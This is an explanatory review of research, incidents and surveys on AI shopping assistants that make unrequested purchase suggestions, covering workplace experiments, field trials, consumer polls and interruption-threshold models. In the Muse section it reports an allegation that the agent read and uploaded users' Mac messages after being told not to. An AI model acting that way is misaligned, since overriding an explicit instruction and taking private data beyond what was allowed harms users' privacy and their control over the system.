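The most direct evidence about self-threat comes from office work. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) ran two vignette experiments, in which full-time workers in the United States read a short story and imagined themselves in it.

In the first experiment, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions of the story they asked for help, and in others they received an unrequested message that began "Hey, let me help you with this". The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. People then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

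| Helper | Threat when requested | Threat when unrequested | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 0.069 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 0.008 |

Across both helpers, whether people had requested the help accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how threatening they rated it, after setting aside the other factors in the experiment (partial eta squared = 0.061). For ChatGPT alone, it accounted for less than 1%, so the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. ChatGPT was already more threatening than Taylor, the colleague, when people had asked for help, while unrequested help was about equally threatening from either. Harari and Amir suggest that people accept a colleague's help more easily because they expect to return the favour, and that this doesn't work with an AI.

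The second experiment, with 571 people, tested whether it matters if the AI waits for an answer before acting. An imaginary PowerPoint assistant either responded to a request, offered help and asked whether to proceed, or delivered a draft presentation without asking first. The average threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft. The overall effect was again small (partial eta squared 0.022), and the offer and the draft did not differ significantly (p = 0.52). If this also holds for shopping, asking users for approval may protect their money without making a suggestion more welcome.

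People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected to use the technology less. But Harari and Amir did not vary the feeling of threat separately, so another feeling could have caused both. They acknowledge that unrequested help may also reduce people's sense of control, and they did not try to rule this out. The message "Hey, let me help you with this" is also rather presumptuous, and a politer one might have been less threatening.

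Other workplace experiments make interruption a less likely explanation for these results. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) tested 199 software developers and found that unrequested help caused self-threat only if the AI was more competent than the developer, even though an interruption from a less competent AI should be at least as annoying. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task mattered to people's identity.

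In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine writing code with an AI assistant. When the assistant helped without being asked, people lost more of the self-esteem they drew from being competent, which made them less satisfied with the system.

### What office stories leave out about shopping

Programmers and consultants earn their living by being good at the tasks in these experiments, but few people's self-image depends on how well they choose an inlet hose. Goutier and colleagues' result therefore suggests that self-threat should usually be weaker in shopping. There may be exceptions, such as when an assistant tells a user they have overpaid for internet service for two years. The suggestion could save them money, but it also points out a mistake, which could be quite painful for someone who is proud of being careful with money.

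The office stories also involve almost no selling motive. ChatGPT earns no commission if a consultant accepts help with a presentation, whereas someone may profit if a user replaces their washing machine. Participants only read about being interrupted, so they don't lose their place in real work. A story also can't reproduce the unease of seeing an assistant mention a repair invoice from one's own email. None of the experiments described so far varied how much the assistant knew about the person, so they can't show how much this unease contributes to resistance.

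Reactance is also hard to test with imagined choices. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compares ways for a chatbot to criticize people's decisions. Its researchers first gave participants an intention to adopt, such as ordering a high-sodium meal. This ensures that the chatbot has something to disagree with, but people may defend an assigned meal less firmly than one they were looking forward to. The office experiments also measured reactions to only one message, and over several months people might get used to unrequested help or grow tired of it.

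### Experiments with real shoppers

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 involve real shoppers, but they mostly measure whether an assistant sells more, not why people resist it. The clearest support for the idea that freedom matters comes from a clothes shop with an AI mirror that scans customers and recommends items to suit their body shape and skin tone. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes two field experiments and several laboratory studies by Guiyang Xiong and three colleagues. Customers bought more and were more satisfied when messages in the shop emphasized that the AI was only offering help. They also felt more in control when they used the system on their own phones instead of the shop's devices.

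This result fits reactance well, because the wording changed how free people felt while the recommendations came from the same system. It is more encouraging than Harari and Amir's finding that an offer was as threatening as a finished draft. The office workers may have cared more about looking competent, while the shoppers cared more about making their own choice. However, the message in the shop did not change who started the exchange, so the experiment can't show whether customers would accept the same advice from an assistant that contacted them at home.

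An assistant can also ask questions before it recommends anything. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports that an assistant designed to collect more information before suggesting products was tested with real customers. They had longer conversations with it than with the standard version, but purchases did not show a statistically significant increase. The conversations may have been longer because customers found the assistant less pushy, or because it needed more messages to reach a recommendation.

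To test whether people resist advice because they suspect a selling motive, researchers need to know whether shoppers noticed one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had people choose an e-book from a real catalogue using an AI assistant or a search page, then asked whether the recommendations had seemed biased and toward which books. The assistant was helping with a task the shoppers had already begun. Asking the same questions after an unsolicited suggestion would help separate people who distrust the seller from people who dislike the intrusion.

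*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the largest experiment, tested an AI sales agent called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. Visitors saw either the ordinary website or one with a chat button and an agent that greeted them once on product pages, after 25 seconds. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than without it (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), and returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance.

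Javo identified itself as an AI. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which purchases fell by more than 79.7% when a chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that people have become less wary of machines, but an AI that speaks first and says it is an AI can evidently increase sales now.

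The greeting may have irritated many visitors even though revenue rose, because a smaller number could have bought enough to make up for it. The chat button was also available to anyone with a question, so some of the extra revenue probably came from people who would have started a conversation without the greeting. To measure the greeting's effect, Tannenbaum would have needed a group of visitors who saw the same button but received no greeting, and the experiment did not include one.

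## How have shoppers reacted to unsolicited AI suggestions so far?

Shoppers have protested when an AI's suggestions looked like advertisements, but many have installed assistants that make suggestions unasked. In December 2025, OpenAI turned off app suggestions in ChatGPT within days of complaints from paying subscribers. Nine months later, Meta's Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store, although reviewers disliked how often it asked for personal data. Surveys from 2026 show that most people don't want an AI to spend their money unsupervised, but few pollsters asked how people feel when an assistant brings up a purchase.

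### A fitness app in a chat about Elon Musk

Some of the first complaints were about voice assistants. In March 2017, some Google Home owners heard a message about the opening of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* in their morning summary, and Google dropped the message after people objected. Amazon's Alexa later irritated owners by following answers with suggestions that began "By the way".

ChatGPT had a similar problem in late 2025, soon after OpenAI added apps from other companies. On December 1, Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the AI company Hyperbolic, shared a screenshot in which ChatGPT recommended the exercise company Peloton's app during a conversation about Elon Musk and xAI. Stan Ventures' *OpenAI Says Peloton Prompt Was No Ad* reports that the post spread quickly on X and that many people asked why a subscriber paying $200 a month would see such a message. Ha (2025) reported in *OpenAI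 says it's turned off app suggestions that look like ads* that other paying subscribers complained about messages for the retailer Target.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT contained no ads and that the company wasn't testing any. It described the Peloton message as part of an unfinished test of ways to help people discover apps. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, was more apologetic. In a reply quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*, he agreed that "anything that feels like an ad needs to be handled with care" and admitted that OpenAI "fell short". The company turned the suggestions off while it worked to make them more precise, and Chen said it was considering a control to let users reduce them or switch them off.

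OpenAI's denial may have been accurate, but the complaints were still reasonable, because the message looked like a sponsored suggestion even if Peloton paid nothing. Chen's two remedies solve different problems. Greater precision would have kept Peloton out of a conversation about Musk, but subscribers who don't want even relevant product suggestions need a way to turn them off. It is unclear how many people were annoyed, since the oddest screenshots are the most likely to spread. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes OpenAI's later tests of labelled advertisements, which users can dismiss, in ChatGPT's free and cheaper versions.

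### Muse and its requests for data

People downloaded Muse 900,000 times in its first week, according to *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (Zetik, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *WIRED*. *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) reported that by September 18, ten days after its release, Muse had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States. It still held that position four days later. In CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, the retail analyst Neil Saunders called Muse an important step toward AI shopping but not "a tipping point".

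The *WIRED* test found that Muse handled shopping tasks better than many earlier agents, but that it repeatedly pushed users to connect their email, bank accounts and documents, and that users couldn't fully turn off its memory. Meta also trained its AI models on people's interactions unless they changed a setting. Meta responded that users are in control and that it sanitizes the data.

Other criticism also focused on privacy. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data, the second most among the AI apps compared by the privacy company Surfshark. Such disclosures cover what an app may collect, so they don't show how much Muse has taken from any one person. On September 28, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) made a more serious accusation, that Muse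 read people's messages on their Macs and uploaded them even after they had told it not to. If the report is accurate, this is much worse than asking too often, because Muse broke an explicit instruction.

These critics mostly objected to the data Muse collects, not the purchases it suggests. But without those accounts, Muse can suggest little more personal than Halloween costumes. Meta therefore has a reason to keep asking for the data, but it asks before users have seen much benefit from sharing it.

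The backlash described in *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity—and drawing heated backlash* (Herrera, 2026) came from Amazon, which has blocked Muse from its website, so it isn't evidence that shoppers object to Muse's suggestions.

### Letting an AI pay

Headlines about consumer surveys often merge several attitudes. Some shoppers may resent getting a message about washing machines during dinner but still think the assistant picked a good one. Others may welcome the message but doubt the choice. Others may be happy with both but still want to approve the $620 purchase themselves. Most of the 2026 surveys measure whether people want to give that final approval, and the results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

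The best example is a survey commissioned by Omnisend, which sells email marketing software to online shops. In January 2026, the research company Cint polled 4,000 shoppers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In Omnisend's *Handing shopping over to AI*, 80% of Americans are comfortable handing over transactions to AI "in some form". Chain Store Age's *Artificial intelligence becomes mainstream shopping tool* left out those last words. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey, because only 8.29% of the 1,072 Americans were "fully comfortable" and 20.28% were "not comfortable at all". The 80% includes everyone who did not give the most negative answer:

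- **Comfortable in some form:** 100% − 20.28% = 79.72%
- **Comfortable only with conditions:** 79.72% − 8.29% = 71.43%

The conditions included approving every purchase. Shoppers who insist on that are comfortable with an AI filling in the order but haven't agreed to let it spend money without their approval.

In an Omnisend survey in early 2025, two-thirds of about 1,000 Americans said they would not let AI make purchases for them even if it got them a better deal, CX Dive and CXM reported. TechRadar's *Consumers are warming up to AI assistants, survey finds* emphasized the third who would. The questions behind this 34% and the 80% a year later were too different to show that acceptance rose.

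Surveys by other organizations produced figures closer to the 8%. Gartner (2026), which advises companies on technology and marketing, asked 322 Americans in January about letting AI make purchase decisions. Even for cheap items such as household supplies, no more than 11% were willing. *Agentic Commerce* (Godreau, 2026) describes a survey of 403 Americans by Clutch, a directory of service agencies. On December 17, 2025, only 4% of them said they would let an AI complete a purchase. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026), from the market research company Ipsos, reports that 15% of Americans would give an AI full autonomy to make purchases.

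People are more willing to let an AI agent spend their money if they can return what it buys. RTB House, which sells advertising technology, found in a survey reported in August 2026 that 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the purchase within seven days. About a third would without that protection, according to Retail Dive.

| Survey | What the AI would do | Share in favour |
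|---|---|---|
| Clutch, in Godreau | Complete a purchase | 4% |
| Omnisend, in Practical Ecommerce | Complete purchases, with the shopper "fully comfortable" | 8% |
| Gartner | Make purchase decisions, for the most favourable products | 11% |
| Ipsos, in Wilson | Buy with full autonomy | 15% |
| Omnisend | Reorder products without the shopper's review | 16% |
| RTB House, in Retail Dive | Spend up to $250 for a millennial, with returns | 42% |
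| Omnisend | Handle transactions "in some form" | 80% |

Wilson also writes that 48% of people would allow AI purchases under $50 without approval, but this figure is misleading. Ipsos asked only the 557 people, out of about 1,500, who said they would let an AI buy things depending on the product or cost. Of these, 22% chose "under $10" and 26% chose "$10-49", for a total of 48%. The shares for all five price ranges add up to 95%, so each person probably picked a single upper limit. In that case, the 48% are only the people whose limit was below $50, and those with higher limits would presumably allow a $40 purchase as well.

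In a larger Ipsos survey from March 2026, 7,954 people in 15 countries who were aware of AI tools said whether they had used AI for various shopping tasks or would consider it. While 52% would not have AI buy items automatically, only 35% ruled out having it monitor prices and buy when they drop. The AI pays in both cases, but in the second it follows a standing instruction with a clear trigger, so people may object less to the payment itself than to not knowing when or why it will happen.

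### Doubting the advice

Broderick (2026) reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Scripps News, November 2, 2026) that consumers reject about six in ten of the products AI shopping assistants suggest. The report's summary attributes the figure to "new research". Shoppers reject most of what they look at, so a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean the suggestions were bad. Someone who asks an assistant to suggest three washing machines and buys one has rejected two-thirds of the suggestions and may be delighted with the help. The figure would count against AI only if people rejected fewer suggestions from a salesperson or an ordinary search page.

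Regret is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because people regret plenty of purchases that no AI suggested. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported on September 23 that some people surveyed by SmartCustomer, which publishes customer reviews, regretted following AI's advice on purchases. Most respondents also thought AI companies had at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind their recommendations. As a review site, SmartCustomer benefits if shoppers feel they need a second opinion.

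Many shoppers check what AI tells them. Gartner surveyed 846 Americans in November and December 2025. Of the people who had turned to AI for help with something they bought recently, 54% felt they needed to verify all of its information, and 62% said it had wasted their time in the end. Product.ai, a company that sells shopping data, found that 86% of people who shop with AI check its recommendations elsewhere before buying, according to KOAA. A careful shopper would also compare a human expert's advice with a few reviews, so checking doesn't necessarily show distrust, but it does mean that AI saves less time than its makers promise.

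Many shoppers also suspect that AI assistants are trying to sell them something. In the 2025 Omnisend survey, 42% felt that AI shopping assistants were more like sales tools than helpful guides. Chain Store Age reported that in a 2026 survey by the marketing company Quad and the Harris Poll, 75% said they would trust AI agents less if brands paid to influence them.

Poor suggestions can also drive people away. The software company Nosto surveyed 2,000 British and American consumers in February 2026, and 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions left the assistant, according to CMOtech. That supports Chen's view that precision matters, although Nosto has an interest in the result because it sells online shops software meant to make suggestions more relevant.

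### Being prompted

Among large surveys, Gartner's came closest to asking about AI that nobody requested. In it, 72% of consumers agreed that generative AI appears in their internet and app use "whether I asked for it or not". That indicates how many people notice such AI, but doesn't measure how much they mind it. Some who agreed may also have been thinking of summaries above their search results rather than suggestions to buy something.

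Zamplia's *AI Trust & Purchase Decisions Survey* (2026), a small survey by a company that runs survey panels, mentioned unrequested suggestions. It asked 316 people in February whether they had noticed AI while shopping online, giving "You might also like" suggestions, personalized advertisements and chatbots as examples. 71% said they had. The question combined all three, so a person who likes chatbots but hates personalized advertisements could give only one answer.

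Clutch and Nosto asked a more informative question: which features people want. In Clutch's survey, 54% wanted alerts when prices drop, and 36% wanted suggestions for better deals or similar products. Only 22% wanted reminders about seasonal purchases, such as those for holidays and birthdays. OpenAI's television refund resembles the price alert, while Muse's offer to order Halloween costumes resembles the seasonal reminder. If the survey is right, people are more interested in messages that might save them money than in reminders to buy things.

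Nosto's results are similar. In its survey, 72% of people expected AI assistants to help them shop. Of those, 59% wanted deal and price-drop alerts, according to Chain Store Age. That is about 42% of everyone surveyed (0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 0.42).

People who ask for price alerts, however, know what the messages will be about, and may not want an assistant to search their email for other things they could buy. Lucidworks, which sells search software to shops, surveyed 400 shoppers for *67% of shoppers want AI to explain products, not buy them* and found them most receptive to AI while comparing products, and less so when discovering products or paying. This is some reason for caution about unsolicited suggestions, which often introduce products the user wasn't considering.

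Ipsos' *Shoppers want AI as a shopping tool, not a salesperson* appears to support this, although it doesn't measure dislike. Only 9% of Americans thought recommendations based on their purchase history were the most useful application of AI in shopping, but people could find such recommendations quite useful and still prefer another feature.

Gartner, Omnisend, Clutch, Nosto and Ipsos all surveyed people before Muse and dots came out in September 2026. Most respondents had never received an unprompted message from an assistant that could read their email, so they may have been imagining something better or worse than the real products.

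### What people do after an AI names a product

People often act on AI advice even though they say they distrust it. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at 20 large online shops. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, visits to the product the assistant named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. On days when people looked at a product page in the shop, 44% of them viewed a product from their own answer, while only 1.5% viewed one from a similar answer given to someone else.

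*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) examined what happened after an assistant recommended a brand that a person had shown no recent interest in. Google searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its website by 2.4 points. Many people therefore arrive through a search, and the shop can't tell that an AI gave them the idea.

Both papers show influence, but about 98 in 100 answers were not followed by a visit to the named product within a day, and the visits that did follow may not have led to purchases. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which helps brands appear in AI answers, so their employer benefits from evidence that these answers bring customers. The most important limitation for unsolicited suggestions is that the people they studied had generally started the conversation. Tannenbaum's experiment with the sales agent Javo is closer to unsolicited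 suggestions because Javo greeted visitors first, but those visitors were already in a shop.

Shoppers' accounts of what they have done are less reliable than browsing records. Omnisend reports that 38% of Americans had completed a purchase inside ChatGPT by January 2026, about four months after OpenAI introduced the feature. In a survey by Rithum, which sells software to online retailers, fewer than 15% of shoppers had completed a purchase through any AI tool, according to Retail Times. The difference between the samples may partly explain the gap, but some of Omnisend's shoppers may also have counted purchases they made after following a link from ChatGPT to a shop.

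The gap between attitudes and behaviour is smaller when the three attitudes are considered separately. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* reports that half of Americans who shop with AI said they had at least sometimes switched from their usual brand because of an AI recommendation. Someone could switch brands this way, check the reviews first and still refuse to let the AI pay, without contradicting themselves.

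Quad's *The New Rules of Retail Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans feel uneasy about how AI might use their personal shopping data. Yet Muse, which asks for a great deal of data, became the most popular free app on American iPhones. These facts may be compatible, because the United States has roughly 270 million adults and Muse's 900,000 downloads amount to about one for every 300 of them. Its first users could all have been people who weren't uneasy.

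### What downloads, retention and opt-outs would show

Muse's downloads in September are good evidence that people want an AI agent, but weak evidence that they want one to suggest purchases. People who downloaded the app were curious enough to try it, but they may not have connected their email, received a suggestion or kept the app for a second day. Chart positions are even less informative, since they depend on what other apps people are installing that week.

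Retention, the share of people still using an app after a month or a year, would show whether Muse is worth its annoyances overall. High retention could make the suggestions look more popular than they are, because people might keep Muse to negotiate their bills and ignore its offers of costumes.

The share of users who switch off unsolicited messages would be a more direct measure, but it depends on the default. ChatGPT Pulse read users' email or calendars only with their permission, so anyone who turned this on had chosen to. When an assistant sends messages by default, a low opt-out rate could mean that people like the messages or that they never found the setting. The most irritated users may also delete the app, which removes them from the calculation. If 10 of 100 users mute the suggestions and another 30 delete the app because of them, the opt-out rate among the remaining 70 is 14%,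 although 40% of the original users rejected the messages.

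## When is an unsolicited suggestion worth making?

An unsolicited suggestion is worth making when the user is likely enough to want it that the expected benefit outweighs the expected annoyance. The likelihood needed varies widely. Telling someone about a $300 refund can make sense even if they will probably ignore the message, but an assistant should be nearly sure that someone wants Halloween costumes before offering to order them. This calculation is simple and dates from 1999, but estimating what a particular person wants at a particular moment is much harder. Most of the studies in which people accepted an AI's initiative were not about shopping.

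### The interruption threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains when software should take the initiative, using a Microsoft program called LookOut as the example. When someone opened an email in Outlook, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want an appointment in their calendar. It could then fill in the appointment, ask whether they wanted one, or do nothing.

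Leaving out the option of asking for now, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either offers it or stays silent. Let B be the benefit of a suggestion the user wants, and C the cost of one they don't want, both compared with silence. If p is the probability that the user wants the suggestion, making it has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm when that value is above zero:

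- pB > (1 − p)C
- pB + pC > C
- p > C/(C + B)

The last fraction is the interruption threshold. If a wanted suggestion is worth 8 points to the user and an unwanted one takes away 2, the threshold is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. An assistant that is 30% sure the user wants the suggestion gains them 1 point on average by making it (0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2), while one that is only 10% sure loses them 1 point on average (0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2).

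A 20% threshold is more permissive than it may sound. Users don't want four out of five of the suggestions that only just pass, so an assistant could follow the rule perfectly and still seem wrong most of the time.

B measures how much better off the user is than if the AI had said nothing, so it is small when the user would have thought of the purchase anyway, as most parents would with Halloween costumes. If a reminder is worth only half a point to them and an unwanted one still does 2 points of harm, the threshold is 2/2.5, or 80%. B must also count only the user's benefit, because adding the provider's commission would lower the threshold without making the user any better off.

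Both numbers change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the screen has room to show the message without covering their work. When people are in a hurry and want help, silence does them more harm, so B rises and the threshold falls.

### Why repeated messages raise the threshold

An unwanted message takes a few seconds of attention, and it may also bring the user closer to switching off all suggestions, including good ones. *Should I send this notification?* describes a short-sighted system that sends every notification, which amounts to assuming that unwanted messages do no harm. The paper instead uses a model of long-term value to decide when to send, and reports a live test of it on Twitter.

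To see how much the future matters, suppose that an unwanted message costs 2 points straight away and that all the assistant's future suggestions together are worth 200 points to the user. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a small risk of losing the user's attention comes to dominate:

| Chance that one more unwanted message makes the user mute the assistant | C | Threshold when B = 8 |
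|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 20% |
| 1% | 2 + 2 = 4 | 33% |
| 3% | 2 + 6 = 8 | 50% |
| 10% | 2 + 20 = 22 | 73% |

If each unwanted message makes users more likely to mute an assistant, one that has already sent several should need a better reason to send another. There is some evidence that people respond to too many messages by blocking them all. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), people spent a day without push notifications, and afterwards more than two-thirds planned to change how they managed them. Almost half said they would use settings such as Do Not Disturb to silence everything, which would also silence useful messages, such as those about refunds.

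### When to ask first

LookOut's third option was to ask whether the user wanted the service. If they don't, a question usually annoys them less than an unwanted action would. If they do, a question is slightly worse than immediate action, because they have to answer it. Horvitz therefore derives two thresholds, one between silence and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting.

An assistant needs to be much surer that the user wants a washing machine before ordering one than before asking about it. Suppose that asking gains 8 points if the user wants the machine and loses 2 if they don't, while ordering it without asking gains 10 points or loses 30, since somebody has to cancel the order or send the machine back. If p is the probability that the user wants the machine, asking is better than staying silent when p is above 20%, as before. Ordering is better than asking only when 10p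 − 30(1 − p) is greater than 8p − 2(1 − p), which requires p to be above 28/30, or about 93%.

An assistant that is 99% sure what a user wants still needs permission, which Tang and colleagues keep separate from any guess about the user's wants. LookOut's users could set both thresholds themselves. A similar setting would suit shopping assistants, because a household close to its overdraft limit has more to lose from an unwanted order.

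### Estimating need

To apply the rule, an assistant has to estimate whether the user needs something, whether now is a good time to suggest it, and whether the user is open to hearing about it from an AI. Someone who needs a cheaper internet plan may still reject the suggestion because it comes during dinner.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate separately the probability that a person needs help and the probability that they will accept it. The second has to exceed a threshold that depends on the first: C divided by C plus the cost of missed help, where the system multiplies the cost of missed help by the probability of need. With a C of 2 and a cost of 8 for missed help, the required probability of acceptance is:

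- **Certain need:** 2/(2 + 8) = 20%
- **50% chance of need:** 2/(2 + 4) = 33%
- **10% chance of need:** 2/(2 + 0.8) ≈ 71%

The test used 233 recorded sequences of people programming, writing and going about daily life. Among offers of help from two 2024 models, 52% of GPT-4o's and 55% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were false alarms. PRISM reduced the false alarm rate to 23%. A panel of three AI models judged which offers people would have wanted, and it agreed with human volunteers 89% of the time.

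Whether a false alarm rate of 52% is acceptable depends on the values of B and C. If B is 8 and C is 2, GPT-4o's offers would have gained users about 2.8 points each on average (0.48 × 8 − 0.52 × 2), even though many individual offers probably fell below the threshold. If C has risen to 8 because users are already irritated, the same offers would lose users about 0.3 points each on average.

The formula also works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when an assistant is 20% sure, it is right one time in five. An assistant that is 30% sure but right only 10% of the time will keep sending messages that each lose the user a point. Fu and colleagues found that poor calibration can make the careful method worse than a crude one. With badly calibrated estimates of need, a fixed cut-off of 50% scored 81% on F1, a measure that penalizes both needless offers and missed ones. The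 threshold that varied with need scored 70%, and one based only on the harm of each kind of error scored 47%.

Making an assistant more cautious doesn't solve this. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) added a filter to two existing assistants, which raised their scores slightly, by 1.4 and 0.9 points. A stricter filter began to remove useful suggestions, and the scores fell.

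One of the few tests set in a shop gives reason for caution about models' judgment. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) showed models short videos of customers and had them decide whether to greet the customers, ask a question, give information, recommend something or leave them alone. On 509 mostly synthetic scenes, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the preferred action 70% of the time. The researchers' own system did so 64% of the time, but only 48% when they withheld its forecast of what would happen if it left the customer alone. An assistant evidently judges better when it considers what the customer would do without it, as B requires.

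The preferred actions in that test came from rules and sales experts, and no customer reacted to them. Zhang and colleagues warn that higher apparent purchase intention is no substitute for the customer's welfare. A model could match the sales experts' choices perfectly and still approach people who would rather be left alone.

An assistant can also mistake a relevant fact for a need. Twenty people tried the wearable assistant in *ProAgent* (2025), and several liked its suggestions about where or what to eat because they often found it hard to decide. But the researchers concluded from their feedback that the presence of a relevant object shouldn't be enough to trigger a suggestion. Similarly, someone with two repair invoices for a washing machine may be content to keep repairing it.

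### Estimating timing and receptiveness

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied the timing of suggestions in real work. In May and June 2025, they gave professional programmers an assistant that offered, unasked, to improve their code. It made 229 offers over five days of use. The programmers opened 52% of the offers made just after they had committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work). When they had just rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%, and one programmer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

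The offers differed in content as well as timing, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be sensible for a shopping assistant not to suggest another washing machine right after someone declines one.

In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of the ten people playing a game similarly objected to an assistant that commented after each move. They rarely objected to what it told them, though, and several liked its explanations when they had asked for them. But a natural break can be hard to detect. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers judged timing by whether a suggestion matched what they were trying to do, regardless of what event had triggered it. Someone who has just paid a bill may be ready to think about money or may want to move on to something else.

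Some people are also more receptive to unsolicited suggestions than others. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed students about AI tutors. Those who expected unrequested help to adapt to them were the most willing to accept it, and those who expected it to be annoying were less willing. Students' views on whether it would affect their autonomy had no clear relationship with acceptance. However, the students were rating an idea and might react differently to a tutor that interrupted them.

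### Assistants whose initiative people accepted

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (May 2026), Xie and Qi tested an assistant for people whose social media feed has become repetitive. After someone scrolls past about 20 posts, the assistant displays a button. If they tap it, the assistant describes the feed, for example as about 75% food and fashion, without telling them what they should read. It then offers three or four options to click, such as more travel posts or a surprise. After they choose, it replaces only 20–30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes.

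Fourteen people used this assistant for 15 minutes, and another 14 used a chat window that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for them to type.

| Measure | Assistant with options | Chat window that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Content categories viewed | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Effort, out of 7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Acceptability of the AI's level of initiative, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

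All the differences except the one in control were statistically significant. Half of the people with the chat window hadn't opened it within five minutes, and some of them said they didn't know what to write.

The experiment can't show that people prefer an AI that speaks first. The assistant spoke only after users had tapped its button, and it also had options and a description of the feed, which the chat window lacked. With 28 people, the experiment could also have missed a small loss of control. Xie and Qi work for Xiaohongshu, whose posts they used, and they measured a single session in which nobody bought anything.

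The researchers interviewed 12 people before building the final version, and nine preferred this moderate amount of initiative to an AI that only answered or one that commented constantly. Participants wanted less initiative when they were concentrating, for example on comparing products before a purchase, which fits the experiments on reactance. An assistant's suggestions may be more welcome when someone is idly browsing than when they have spent a week researching washing machines.

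In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (February 2026), Xuan, Wu and colleagues tried to teach an assistant when people welcome initiative, before it had interacted with any users. A language model played 1,000 people with different jobs, ages and routines, and reacted to an assistant's proposals during a simulated week. This produced about 100,000 examples of preferences on matters such as timing, independence and tone. One was that the assistant should always ask before purchases over $50.

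After training on these examples, a small model agreed with the simulated users about when to speak 82% of the time, up from 14%. The result depended heavily on which model simulated the users. In a further test, agreement was 88% with GPT-4.1, which had also produced the training data, but 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1. If the models' simulations of what people want differ this much, at least some of them must be inaccurate.

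The researchers also showed 34 real people pairs of responses to illustrated everyday situations. People preferred the personalized response in 62% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a second part of the study, an assistant that adapted to participants' feedback over ten interactions got higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than one that didn't. That result is suggestive at best because each group had only about 11 people, and the participants were judging stories instead of receiving messages on their own phones.

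The study of the clothes shop with an AI mirror is more relevant because its customers spent their own money. The paper on it, *Enhancing Consumer Decision-Making with AI* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes five laboratory experiments and one field experiment, although Syracuse University mentions two in the field. Customers who felt more autonomous bought more and were less likely to return what they had bought. The University of Miami's *AI meets its human match* (2025) reports both changes in the field study, but neither university says how large they were.

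Hou and colleagues explain this by arguing that the AI can recommend what suits most people of a certain build, but can't account for a shopper's personal reasons for wanting or avoiding a garment. Shoppers who feel that the decision is theirs give those reasons more weight, so they end up with clothes that suit them better. The fall in returns supports this explanation, since merely pressuring people into buying would probably have increased returns. However, the experiment didn't vary who started the exchange.

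### Rules for timing, frequency and control

**The assistant should limit how often it writes.** The best evidence is a randomized experiment in *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), which followed 1,108 users of a behaviour-change tool over 528 days. The tool asked users how demanding they wanted it to be, and those asked on 25% of their visits kept using it longer than those asked on every visit. That rate may not be right for shopping, and any particular limit, such as two suggestions a week, is a matter of judgment. Two offers of costumes could also use up the limit before the television refund came along, so the assistant should save its messages for the most valuable suggestions.

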